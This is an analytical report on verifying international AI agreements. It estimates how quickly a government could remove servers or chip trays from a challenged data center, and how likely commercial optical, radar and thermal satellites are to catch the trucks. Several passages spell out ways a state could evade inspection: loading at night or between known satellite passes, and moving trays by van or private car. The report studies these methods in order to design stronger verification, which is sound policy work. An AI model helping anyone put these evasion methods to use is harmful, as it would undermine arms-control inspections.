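At a secret site, analysts would not know which design was inside. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. That would help only if someone photographed the building at that stage.

A government might need to remove only some of the racks. If a treaty allowed 80 megawatts, removing a fifth of them would bring the site within the limit and take only about ten trucks.

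Workers could also leave the racks and take only the chips, which sit in 18 flat trays in each GB300 rack, four to a tray. Each tray weighs at most 83 kilograms, because all 18 together can't weigh more than the rack. If the trays make up half the rack's weight, removing all 12,000 would take about 25 truckloads instead of 50. Inspectors could tell from the empty racks that trays had been removed, but not where they had gone. A tray could probably fit in a private car, which inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention are not allowed to search.

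### How fast crews could clear the halls

The best-documented hurried removal of servers took place in December 2022, when Elon Musk decided to empty part of a Twitter data center in Sacramento, California. Managers had told him a safe move would take six to nine months. His team moved more than 700 racks in three days, using every available truck in the city, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023).

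At that pace, crews would move about 470 of the 660 racks in 48 hours, or roughly 70 percent. But the Twitter racks weighed about 2,500 pounds each. If crews moved the same weight per hour, they would move only about 530 of the 990 tons in that time, a little over half.

By 3 p.m. on the first day of the move, the team had loaded only four racks onto a truck, according to Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story*, which quotes at length from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Musk had pried open the floor with a pocket knife to reach the plugs. The movers used no crates and tied the racks down with store-bought straps. A government that had rehearsed the job and had trained crews and trucks standing by could avoid much of this delay.

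Liquid cooling would slow the removal, because crews would have to disconnect each GB300 rack from the coolant pipes and perhaps drain it. They would also have more reason to be careful, since the servers and network equipment in 100 megawatts of IT power cost about $2.6 billion by Epoch AI's estimates, or some $50 million per truckload. Musk later called the Sacramento shutdown a mistake because it caused failures at Twitter, but a government emptying a secret site would worry less about keeping a service online.

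Ordinary removals are far slower. CompuCycle, a company that does this work, says in *What to Expect During a Data Center Decommission or Relocation* that a job with 45 full racks may take several crews several days. If "several" means three days, removing 660 racks at that rate would take 44 days. More crews would shorten this, until they got in each other's way in the halls and at the loading docks.

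Meta has cleared much larger sites. It emptied five working data centers and built a cluster of 129,000 chips in them "in a matter of months" (Meta, 2025). *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the company had to move thousands of racks while keeping its services running. Meta's pace is weak evidence of how fast a panicked government could work, but the move shows that a company can have a lawful reason to truck out thousands of racks.

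Removing only the trays could be much quicker. Swapping a tray in a Vera Rubin rack takes about five minutes, according to Hashrate Index. If each rack has 18 trays, like the GB300, 460 racks would hold about 8,300 trays, and pulling them all would take roughly 690 crew-hours. Thirty crews could finish in 23 hours, just before the inspected state would have to start keeping its own record. They would also need time to carry and pack the trays.

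Full removal within 48 hours therefore looks difficult if crews move whole racks and plausible if they move trays. Partial removal looks feasible either way. Even if crews only matched Twitter's pace in racks per day, they could remove about 230 racks in the first 24 hours. Those racks would hold nearly 17,000 chips, slightly more than Meta used in its 54-day training run, and the chips would be newer.

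Most of the work of removing the racks happens indoors. Crews could unplug racks for a day and a half with nothing unusual in the yard, then bring in the trucks for a few hours. If 50 trucks each spent an hour at a dock and the whole loading took six hours, about eight would be there at any time. With fewer docks or trucks, the removal would take longer. Ten trucks on a four-hour round trip to a hiding place would need 20 hours to carry the same 50 loads.

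### Satellite performance in late 2026

Satellite pictures have to be sharp enough to show trucks and frequent enough to catch them leaving. The American company BlackSky makes the strongest claims about speed. Its web page about its newest optical satellites, *Gen-3*, advertises pictures with 35-centimeter pixels, hourly revisits, and delivery in as little as 60 minutes.

Thermal and radar satellites could fill some of the gaps.

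| | BlackSky Gen-3 (optical) | HotSat-2 (thermal) | Radar satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered by one pixel | 35 cm wide | 3.5 m wide | Depends on the satellite and how it is used |
| Size of a 15-meter truck in the picture | About 43 by 7 pixels | About 4 pixels by 1 | Depends on the pixel size |
| Chances to take a picture | One an hour, by the company's account | Up to about two a day | Depends on the number of satellites |
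| At night | Limited by the available light | Works | Works |
| Under thick cloud | Blocked | Blocked | Works |

BlackSky (2026) published a sharp picture of a port and railyard in South Africa, taken days after the launch of its fourth Gen-3 satellite. The picture supports the company's claim about detail, but a single picture can't show how often the company can photograph the same place. In the same announcement, from March 2026, BlackSky refers to "daily service" at 35 centimeters, which could mean one picture a day or just that customers can order pictures every day.

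The hourly claim is believable for the 12 Gen-3 satellites that BlackSky planned to have in orbit by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot, but not for the four it had in March. This is a rough estimate that assumes each satellite would have two chances a day to photograph a site, the rate SatVu expects from its own satellites. At that rate, 12 satellites would provide a chance every hour on average, and four would provide one every three hours. Some of those chances would fall at night. BriefGlance's *BlackSky Accelerates Gen-3 Satellite Deployment, Expands Global Availability* lists night pictures among the satellites' capabilities, but a floodlit yard would be much easier to photograph than one where the drivers had switched off their lights.

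Vantor, another satellite company, already markets regular monitoring of data centers, including automatic detection of new activity and changes in how people enter a site. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) gives no revisit interval or delivery time, so it can't be used to estimate what the company could catch in 48 hours.

A good, inexpensive test would be to choose a data center whose owner agrees to share its gate log, order every available satellite picture of the site for 48 hours, and count how many of the logged trucks appear in them. Repeating the test in different seasons would give measured values for the revisit interval and the share of usable looks.

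How quickly a picture arrives matters mainly for following the trucks. If it arrives an hour after the satellite took it, a truck averaging 80 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 80 kilometers by road. A circle of that radius covers about 20,000 square kilometers. The lowest commercial price the Federation of American Scientists gives is about $15 per square kilometer, so photographing the whole circle once would cost about $300,000. Inspectors could still use the first picture the next day as a reason to ask what the trucks had carried.

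Tracking moving vehicles continuously would be more useful than taking extra snapshots, because it could link a truck at the gate to the warehouse where it unloads. BlackSky's data sheet, also titled *Gen-3*, lists automatic detection of vehicles in the company's images, but motion detection only for aircraft and ships. Governments may have better sensors, but they may also keep the sensors' performance secret from the inspectors they are helping, as UNSCOM found in Iraq.

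### The chance of catching the loading

The chance of a usable picture depends on how many hours the trucks are visible (*d*), how many hours pass between looks (*T*), and the chance that any one look is usable (*q*).

If the loading is shorter than the interval between looks, at most one look falls within it. This happens with a chance of *d*/*T*, and the look also has to be usable:

chance of a usable picture = *q* × *d*/*T*  (when *d* is less than *T*)

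If the loading lasts longer, about *d*/*T* looks fall within it. Each one fails with a chance of 1 − *q*, and the trucks escape only if every look fails:

chance of a usable picture ≈ 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*d*/*T*)  (when *d* is at least *T*)

The second formula is approximate because *d*/*T* may not be a whole number. If looks are three hours apart, a four-hour loading sometimes includes one look and sometimes two. With *q* = 0.6, the formula gives a 71 percent chance of detection, while averaging over the two cases gives 68 percent.

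With a look every three hours and a 60 percent chance that each is usable (*q* = 0.6), satellites would catch six hours of loading 84 percent of the time, but a van that stopped for 20 minutes only about 7 percent of the time. The table keeps *q* at 0.6 and changes the interval between looks.

| Time the vehicles are visible | A look every hour | Every 3 hours | Every 12 hours | Every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
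| 20 minutes | 20% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 6 hours | 99.6% | 84% | 30% | 15% |
| 24 hours | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 84% | 60% |

If BlackSky really photographed the site every hour, a six-hour loading would almost certainly appear in a usable picture. If "daily service" means one look a day, the chance is 15 percent. Whether satellites could catch the trucks therefore depends heavily on how often BlackSky photographs the site, a figure the company has a strong incentive to present favorably.

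The chance of detection also depends on *q*, the share of looks that are usable. In a cloudy region where *q* is only 30 percent, the chance of catching six hours of loading with looks every three hours falls from 84 to 51 percent.

### Cloud, darkness and a careful government

The formulas assume that satellite looks are evenly spaced, that one bad look doesn't make the next more likely to be bad, and that the government doesn't plan around the satellites. All three assumptions make the satellites seem more likely to catch the trucks than they really are.

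Cloud often lasts for hours. If it either covers the site for all six hours of loading or stays away, the second look fails whenever the first one does, and the chance of catching the loading is 60 percent instead of 84. Sixteen independent looks in 48 hours would almost certainly include a usable one, but if the site stayed either cloudy or clear the whole time, the chance of a usable look would be only 60 percent.

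Optical satellite pictures are also clustered in daylight hours. Suppose a satellite company takes eight pictures a day, one every 90 minutes from 7:00 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. That averages one picture every three hours over the full day, but none of them would show a government loading its trucks from 7:00 p.m. to 1:00 a.m.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a government could also load trucks between passes. It could split the six hours of loading into three two-hour sessions and clear the yard before each pass. If it timed the sessions at random, the satellites would have a 40 percent chance of catching each one and a 78 percent chance of catching at least one. If it knew the time of every pass, their chance would be zero. Avoiding every pass would be hard if the requesting state used several companies' satellites as well as its own. If satellites passed every hour, a government would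 barely have time to fill a truck and drive it out of sight.

Radar would close some of these gaps. Suppose, using invented figures, that radar satellites took a picture of the site every six hours and 90 percent of the pictures were good enough to show trucks at the docks. They would catch a six-hour loading 90 percent of the time, even at night or under cloud. Combined with the optical satellites' 84 percent, the chance would rise to about 98 percent in good conditions. On a cloudy night it would stay at 90 percent, because only the radar could see the trucks. An analyst might also need several earlier radar pictures to tell a row of trailers from permanent metal structures beside the hall.

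If the government used vans instead of trucks, it would need more trips, so satellites would be more likely to photograph one, but a picture of a single van at a data center would draw little attention. A van that can carry a ton could take at least 12 trays, or 48 chips, so twenty vans could remove about 960 chips, or 2 percent of the total. If each van stopped for 20 minutes at an unrelated time during the 48 hours, satellites would have about a 75 percent chance of photographing at least one.

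### Ordinary trucks at a data center

Even with a usable picture, an analyst might not recognize a removal. A rack is about 60 centimeters by 1.1 meters from above, so in a picture with 35-centimeter pixels it would cover about two pixels by three. An analyst could not tell it from any other crate, and workers loading at an enclosed dock would never bring it into the open, so the picture would usually show only trucks.

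The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 assessment, written by a trained imagery analyst, concludes that vehicles at a working data center are not significant signs of activity by themselves, because they mainly show that staff are on site. It finds optical images much better for tracking construction, which changes large areas of ground, than for tracking activity after a site opens.

Construction often continues after a data center opens. Companies open large sites in stages, so one hall may be training a model while crews pour concrete for the next. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the October 2025 picture shows an unpaved lot with what are probably mobile containers, next to a data center that was already running. A new 100-megawatt hall would also need about 60 truckloads of crated racks, and from above, a truck leaving empty after a delivery looks the same as one leaving full.

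The pace of the removal affects how much it would stand out. Suppose trucks visit the site around the clock, each staying an hour, with two there on average.

- **Fast removal:** Fifty extra trucks over six hours raise the average from two to about ten. If ordinary visits are independent of each other, ten or more trucks would appear together in only about one ordinary picture in 20,000.
- **Slow removal:** Fifty extra trucks over 48 hours raise the average from two to three. An ordinary picture would show three or more trucks about a third of the time.

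A government that loads the trucks quickly gives satellites fewer chances to photograph the work but makes each picture much more striking, while one that loads slowly gives them many chances to photograph something that looks normal.

Analysts could partly counter the slow method by adding up the trucks seen in all the pictures. With a look every three hours and *q* at 0.6, they would have about ten usable pictures in 48 hours. They would count about 20 trucks in an ordinary two-day period and 30 during the removal. An ordinary total would reach 30 by chance about 2 percent of the time, but real truck traffic is less regular than this calculation assumes. A delivery of new servers or a day of concrete work could easily add ten trucks to the count. As with the Iraqi depots, the more common such traffic is at innocent sites, the weaker the evidence.

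Some details in the images would help analysts judge whether trucks are removing servers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. Ten trailers lined up at a finished data hall, with no building work nearby, would therefore be odder than ten at a half-built campus. A government would move servers in closed trailers, whose purpose is less obvious from above than that of concrete mixers or open trucks full of soil.

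A baseline of earlier pictures would be valuable but may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in it are in the United States, so an undeclared data center abroad is more likely to be missing. Analysts might well start watching such a site only once they suspect it, and so have weeks of pictures instead of years.

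### Who can get the pictures

Commercial satellites have made it much easier for people outside governments to check a site, but recent, sharp pictures are still expensive. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of one at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, a picture every three hours would cost $16,000 for the 48-hour wait and $720,000 for a three-month baseline. A government could easily pay this to check on $2.6 billion worth of equipment, but few research groups could.

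Older pictures are cheaper and easier to find. Google Earth offers many for free, but users can't choose the date. An outside researcher could probably use them to learn where a data center's gates and loading docks are, but would have to pay for pictures of a specific night.

A requesting state on bad terms with Washington might have trouble buying BlackSky's pictures, even if it had the money. The company hopes to sell its service to American agencies and other governments, and TechSpot expects interest from organizations considered "friendly" to the United States. A company that relies on government contracts might also find it hard to refuse if an official asked it to hold back a picture of an ally's data center.

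The long waits for commercial pictures of Dair Alzour and the Isfahan convoy are reasons to take this seriously, although they don't show who was responsible. In both cases, outsiders could not study the site during the activity.

Pictures from a government's own satellites come with stricter limits on their use, as David Kay found in Iraq and the IAEA found in Syria. A requesting state might see ten trailers at the loading docks and refuse to reveal how it knew. Its inspectors could still examine the hall behind those docks more closely, but they could not show their hosts the picture and ask for the drivers' names.

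A commercial picture avoids that problem if the buyer has the right to share it, but it may be less sharp than the secret one or taken at a less useful time. The requesting state could use its secret picture to decide when and where to order a commercial one, provided the trucks were still there when the next commercial satellite passed.

Delays in releasing a picture can matter as much as delays in taking it. If trucks leave at hour 20 and officials approve the picture for inspectors at hour 60, the inspectors can still ask what the trucks were carrying, but by then a truck averaging 60 kilometers an hour could have driven 2,400 kilometers.

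## Draft AI treaties and an hour-by-hour watch on a challenged data center

A treaty could give trucks less time to leave the site before inspectors arrive, or ban them from leaving. No AI agreement in force does either, because none lets a state demand an inspection of another state's data center. Such rules exist only in proposals, most of which treat satellites as a way to find secret data centers.

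### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips exceeds that limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

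The draft's definition of national technical means covers intercepted signals and cyber operations as well as the satellites and remote sensors of the missile treaties, and it names thermal imagery. Article X bars the parties from interfering with each other's technical means or deliberately concealing things from them, without START I's exceptions for shelters and routine cover. A government that ran electric heaters to keep its chillers warm while crews removed the servers would probably be breaking this rule, but someone would have to prove what the heaters were for. The draft does not require anyone to display equipment for satellites.

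Any party could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about dangerous AI work. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would then have to approve the inspection by consensus. This reverses the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Under the draft, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centers or an ally's. Other states would have no veto, though none would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

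Once the council calls for an inspection, the inspected state has 24 hours to let the team into the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state up to 120 hours after it learns the location. During the 24 hours, the site "may be surveilled", and officials from a party may inspect any people or vehicles leaving. This is a stronger right than the convention gives, because it starts at once and includes private cars.

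It isn't clear who would use an hour-by-hour watch. Article X does not specify which party's officials would stand at the gates, how they would get there or where the perimeter would run. Only people already in the country could arrive in the first few hours. The draft would place foreign inspectors at some declared data centers. It also suggests that teams should be able to reach every declared site from an international airport within 12 hours, but an undeclared site could be much farther away. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, although lists agreed in advance should limit the delay.

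The accused government might also have more than 24 hours' warning. If the site were in the United States or China, that country would learn of the request when the council discussed it. A worried state may also use the draft's dispute procedure before going to the council, though it doesn't have to. That procedure gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council called for an inspection as soon as the five days ended, the accused would have had 144 hours' warning in all.

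Sharing pictures could be even harder than it was for David Kay in Iraq, because the draft's technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A third country that submitted a secret satellite picture of a Chinese data center would therefore be handing it to China.

### A standing limit on moving chips

A separate article requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad, and the technical body must approve the move. This is in effect a permanent freeze on chips, but like the INF Treaty's freeze on missiles, it does not cover closed trucks that carry none of the restricted items. The draft also allows emergency transfers for safety or security, with notice "as soon as practicable", so a government caught moving servers on the first night could say it feared an attack on the site.

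At a declared site, inspectors would have a second way to detect that chips had been removed. Each party must keep a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction. If the register listed 48,000 chips and inspectors found 40,000, the operator would have to explain the missing 8,000 even if no satellite had photographed a truck.

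Watching from above matters most at an undeclared site. Such a site has no register, so the best record of what it held might be a few pictures of its cooling equipment and a count of the trucks that left.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centers. Several small sites may also be able to train a model together, so finding only the big ones would not be enough. They think searching for data centers might work if a treaty only had to cover sites with more than 50,000 chips.

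Their plan for declared sites relies on equipment at the site rather than overhead. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, then leave cameras and perimeter controls to catch anyone taking chips out. Later, chips could report their location by timing replies from servers around the world. This could show that a chip had been moved, which a picture of a closed truck can't, but only after someone plugged the chip in again. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions of this technology were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

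*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also gives satellites a minor role. It describes six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Satellite and aerial pictures are among 15 "supplementary" methods, as are inspections of undeclared sites. A method falls in this group if a determined state could clearly evade it or if it covers too little to settle any of the main questions.

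But evading one method can make another more effective. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and someone there could report it. A hurried removal carries the same risk, because fifty truckloads need movers, drivers and somewhere to unload, and anyone involved might talk.

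### The 10-megawatt threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, six include challenge inspections, and five include both. The paper lists satellites among the ways to find hidden sites and challenge inspections among the ways to control known ones. This scheme is reasonable but has no obvious place for satellites that watch a site while inspectors are on their way.

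They conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. The reason is mostly cooling:

- **10 megawatts:** The site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 43 percent of larger ones.
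- **1 megawatt:** Air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too.
- **0.1 megawatts:** The whole data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

The threshold is based on thin evidence from a single image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real threshold could be anywhere in that range or could vary with the type of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

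The result also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if it were deliberately concealed. The number of untraced chips sets a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Public research had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they expect that further work could trace all but about a million.

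Even at the optimistic threshold, a site would hold 10,000 H100s, 625 times the 16 that the 2025 draft would allow outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, so they also rely on sales records, informants and domestic police.

### Why a known site is a different problem

A search for hidden sites has to cover a whole country, but it can take months. Cooling towers don't move, so if cloud hides them one week, a satellite can take another picture the next, and one good picture may be enough.

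When a state has named the site, analysts know exactly where to look but have only a day or two. They need to detect changes, such as trailers arriving or chillers shutting down, and if they miss an observation, they may not be able to make it later. A classifier that recognizes every large data center would not help them count the trucks at one of them.

The 10-megawatt threshold doesn't apply to this task, because once an informant gives the address of a 3-megawatt site, a satellite can photograph its loading dock as clearly as any other. Small sites are harder to catch because crews can empty them in a few trips. At 150 kilowatts a rack, 3 megawatts can power 20 racks, which fit in two truckloads. Suppose each truck spends an hour at the dock, satellites photograph the dock every three hours, and 60 percent of the images are usable. The chance of getting a usable image of at least one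 truck is then 36 percent. It rises to 67 percent for a 10-megawatt site, which takes five truckloads to empty, and to almost 100 percent for a 100-megawatt site, which takes 50.

These two tasks help explain a disagreement about satellite pictures. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that they have limited value for tracking computing power, because analysts can't easily learn the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied in 2026 that this is true of equipment indoors, but that pictures are still valuable for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity.

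Its evidence includes a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the builder, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. A satellite picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

This case shows that satellite pictures can expose a false or at least premature claim, but it took eight pictures over 18 months. The two closest together were 13 days apart, so a 48-hour removal could easily have fallen between them. Heim and Pilz's doubts therefore matter more during a waiting period, when the main question is whether the chips are still inside. The Federation's methods are more useful beforehand, for estimating the site's capacity and locating its docks.

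The Federation is more doubtful than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding data centers whose locations are unknown. It warns that even very large ones may look too generic to find. Both could be right, because recognizing a data center in a picture of one is easier than finding one among all the warehouses in a country.

Public archives give only a weak baseline for known sites. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026, with pictures and a construction timeline for each. For Google's data center in Omaha, which has 237 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI lists five high-resolution pictures, the latest from May 13, 2026. These can show how the campus grew, but not how many trucks normally visit on a weekday.

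### What each sensor could add, hour by hour

The tables in the rest of this section are original estimates that nobody has tested at a real site. They assume the undeclared 100-megawatt data center from the earlier example and the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable. They also assume that the inspected state learns the location at 6 a.m., with 12 hours of daylight ahead.

Optical satellites image the site every 90 minutes by day, radar satellites every six hours, and a thermal satellite once by day and once by night. Sixty percent of the optical and thermal images are usable, as are 90 percent of the radar images. These figures are assumptions, and a cloudy week would lower the usable share of optical and thermal images.

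| Evidence | Hour 0 (6 a.m.) | Hour 1 (7 a.m.) | Hour 12 (6 p.m.) | Hour 24 (6 a.m.) | Hour 48 (6 a.m.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Earlier pictures of docks, gates and usual traffic | 40% chance of a first look | About 5 looks at the docks | Nothing new since dusk | About 10 looks in all, enough for a rough truck count |
| Radar | Earlier pictures, by day and night | 15% chance of a first look | About 2 looks | About 4 looks, half of them at night | About 7 looks |
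| Thermal | Which chillers were warm last night | 5% chance of a first look | 60% chance of a daytime look, which sunlight may confuse | 60% chance of a night look that could show a cold hall | 84% chance of at least one night look |
| Power | Normal load or gas use, if anyone publishes it | A sudden drop, if there is a live meter feed | The day's scheduled gas deliveries | A full day to compare with normal use | A second day to compare |
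| Vehicle records from the gates | None | None required | None required | The inspected state's log begins | The inspectors' log begins |

Each kind of evidence depends on someone who may not want to share it, and has its own blind spots.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | Satellite companies or the requesting state | Anything at night without good lighting, under cloud or inside a closed trailer |
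| Radar | Satellite companies or the requesting state | Cargo, and trucks that come and go between looks |
| Thermal | SatVu or a government with similar satellites | Whether switched-off chips are still in the hall |
| Power | The utility, grid operator or pipeline company, which the inspected state may control | A shutdown that batteries, turbines or heaters disguise |
| Vehicle records from the gates | The inspected state, then the inspectors | Everything before hour 24, and the contents of private cars |

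Surveillance is weakest on the first night, from hour 12 to hour 24. Optical satellites cannot see an unlit yard, and the inspected state does not yet have to record departures. Crews could spend the day unplugging racks indoors, then load the trucks between 6 p.m. and midnight. Radar would get one look in those six hours, with a 90 percent chance of a usable picture, but even a clear picture of ten trailers would show nothing unlawful.

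The requesting state could improve its chances by naming the site at 6 p.m. instead. The unrecorded night would then come before crews had time to prepare. If the government waited for daylight to move the equipment, optical satellites could photograph the trucks. If it waited for the second night, it would have to log the trucks or falsify the log, and a single radar image could reveal the false entries. The earlier timing would help less if the government had rehearsed the removal or had heard about the request from a council member.

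Power data would add little in most versions of this case. A secret site is unlikely to have a meter that outsiders can read, and its gas supplier would probably not post deliveries online.

### The same site under an immediate freeze

Now suppose the treaty's ban on closed vehicles leaving the site starts as soon as the inspected state learns the location, and inspectors have to arrive within nine hours, as they had to at most START I sites. The table shows how much equipment crews could have removed from the building by each deadline. The rack figures use Twitter's pace and the 660 GB300 racks in the example. The tray figures assume a site with 460 Vera Rubin racks and 30 crews, each taking five minutes a tray.

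| Hours of work | Racks removed, of 660 | Trays removed, of 8,300 | Deadline at that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 360 | START I's freeze begins |
| 9 | 90 | 3,200 | START I's inspectors arrive |
| 24 | 230 | All | The inspected state begins its log under the Chemical Weapons Convention; the 2025 draft requires access |
| 48 | 470 | All | The convention's inspectors arrive |

The first row is a good reason to start the freeze immediately. START I's one-hour allowance was short for a missile base, but under the same allowance a government with trucks waiting could lawfully remove ten GB300 racks. Those racks hold 720 chips, 45 times as many as the 2025 draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, and each chip is more powerful than an H100.

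A nine-hour wait also lets the requesting state make much better use of daylight. If it names the site at 6 a.m., the inspectors arrive by 3 p.m., so the government has no night hours for loading. Optical satellites would get four looks during six hours of loading. If cloud affects each look independently, the chance that at least one is usable is 97 percent. If cloud covers the site for either the whole period or none of it, the chance is 60 percent, and adding one radar look raises it to 96 percent.

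The biggest gain from a freeze would be that pictures of trucks could provide stronger evidence. Without a freeze, closed trucks are weak evidence because innocent sites have them too. Under a freeze, honest operators would keep their closed trucks inside the perimeter, so a picture of one on the road outside would be strong evidence, provided analysts could show that it had left after the freeze began.

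Unlike START I's rule, a freeze at a data center would have to cover cars and vans, because trays of chips fit in them. Until the inspectors came, the inspected state's own guards would have to open the trunk of every car that left. A guilty government could have them wave some cars through, and satellite images could not show which cars had been searched.

The nine-hour deadline would also be hard to meet at an undeclared site, because a team flying in without agreed boundaries might need the convention's full 48 hours. If two trucks an hour normally visit the data center, a freeze would trap 18 trucks over nine hours and 96 over 48 hours, unless the operator turned deliveries away. Companies would resist a rule that could close their gates for two days because of an accusation.

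Drafters could soften the rule by borrowing from the displays that the missile treaties required. Closed trucks could leave the docks, but they would have to park in an open, floodlit yard within the perimeter until inspectors had looked inside them. Deliveries could continue as long as the yard had room. Satellites would also be much less likely to miss a truck parked for 20 hours than one that passes through the gate in a minute.
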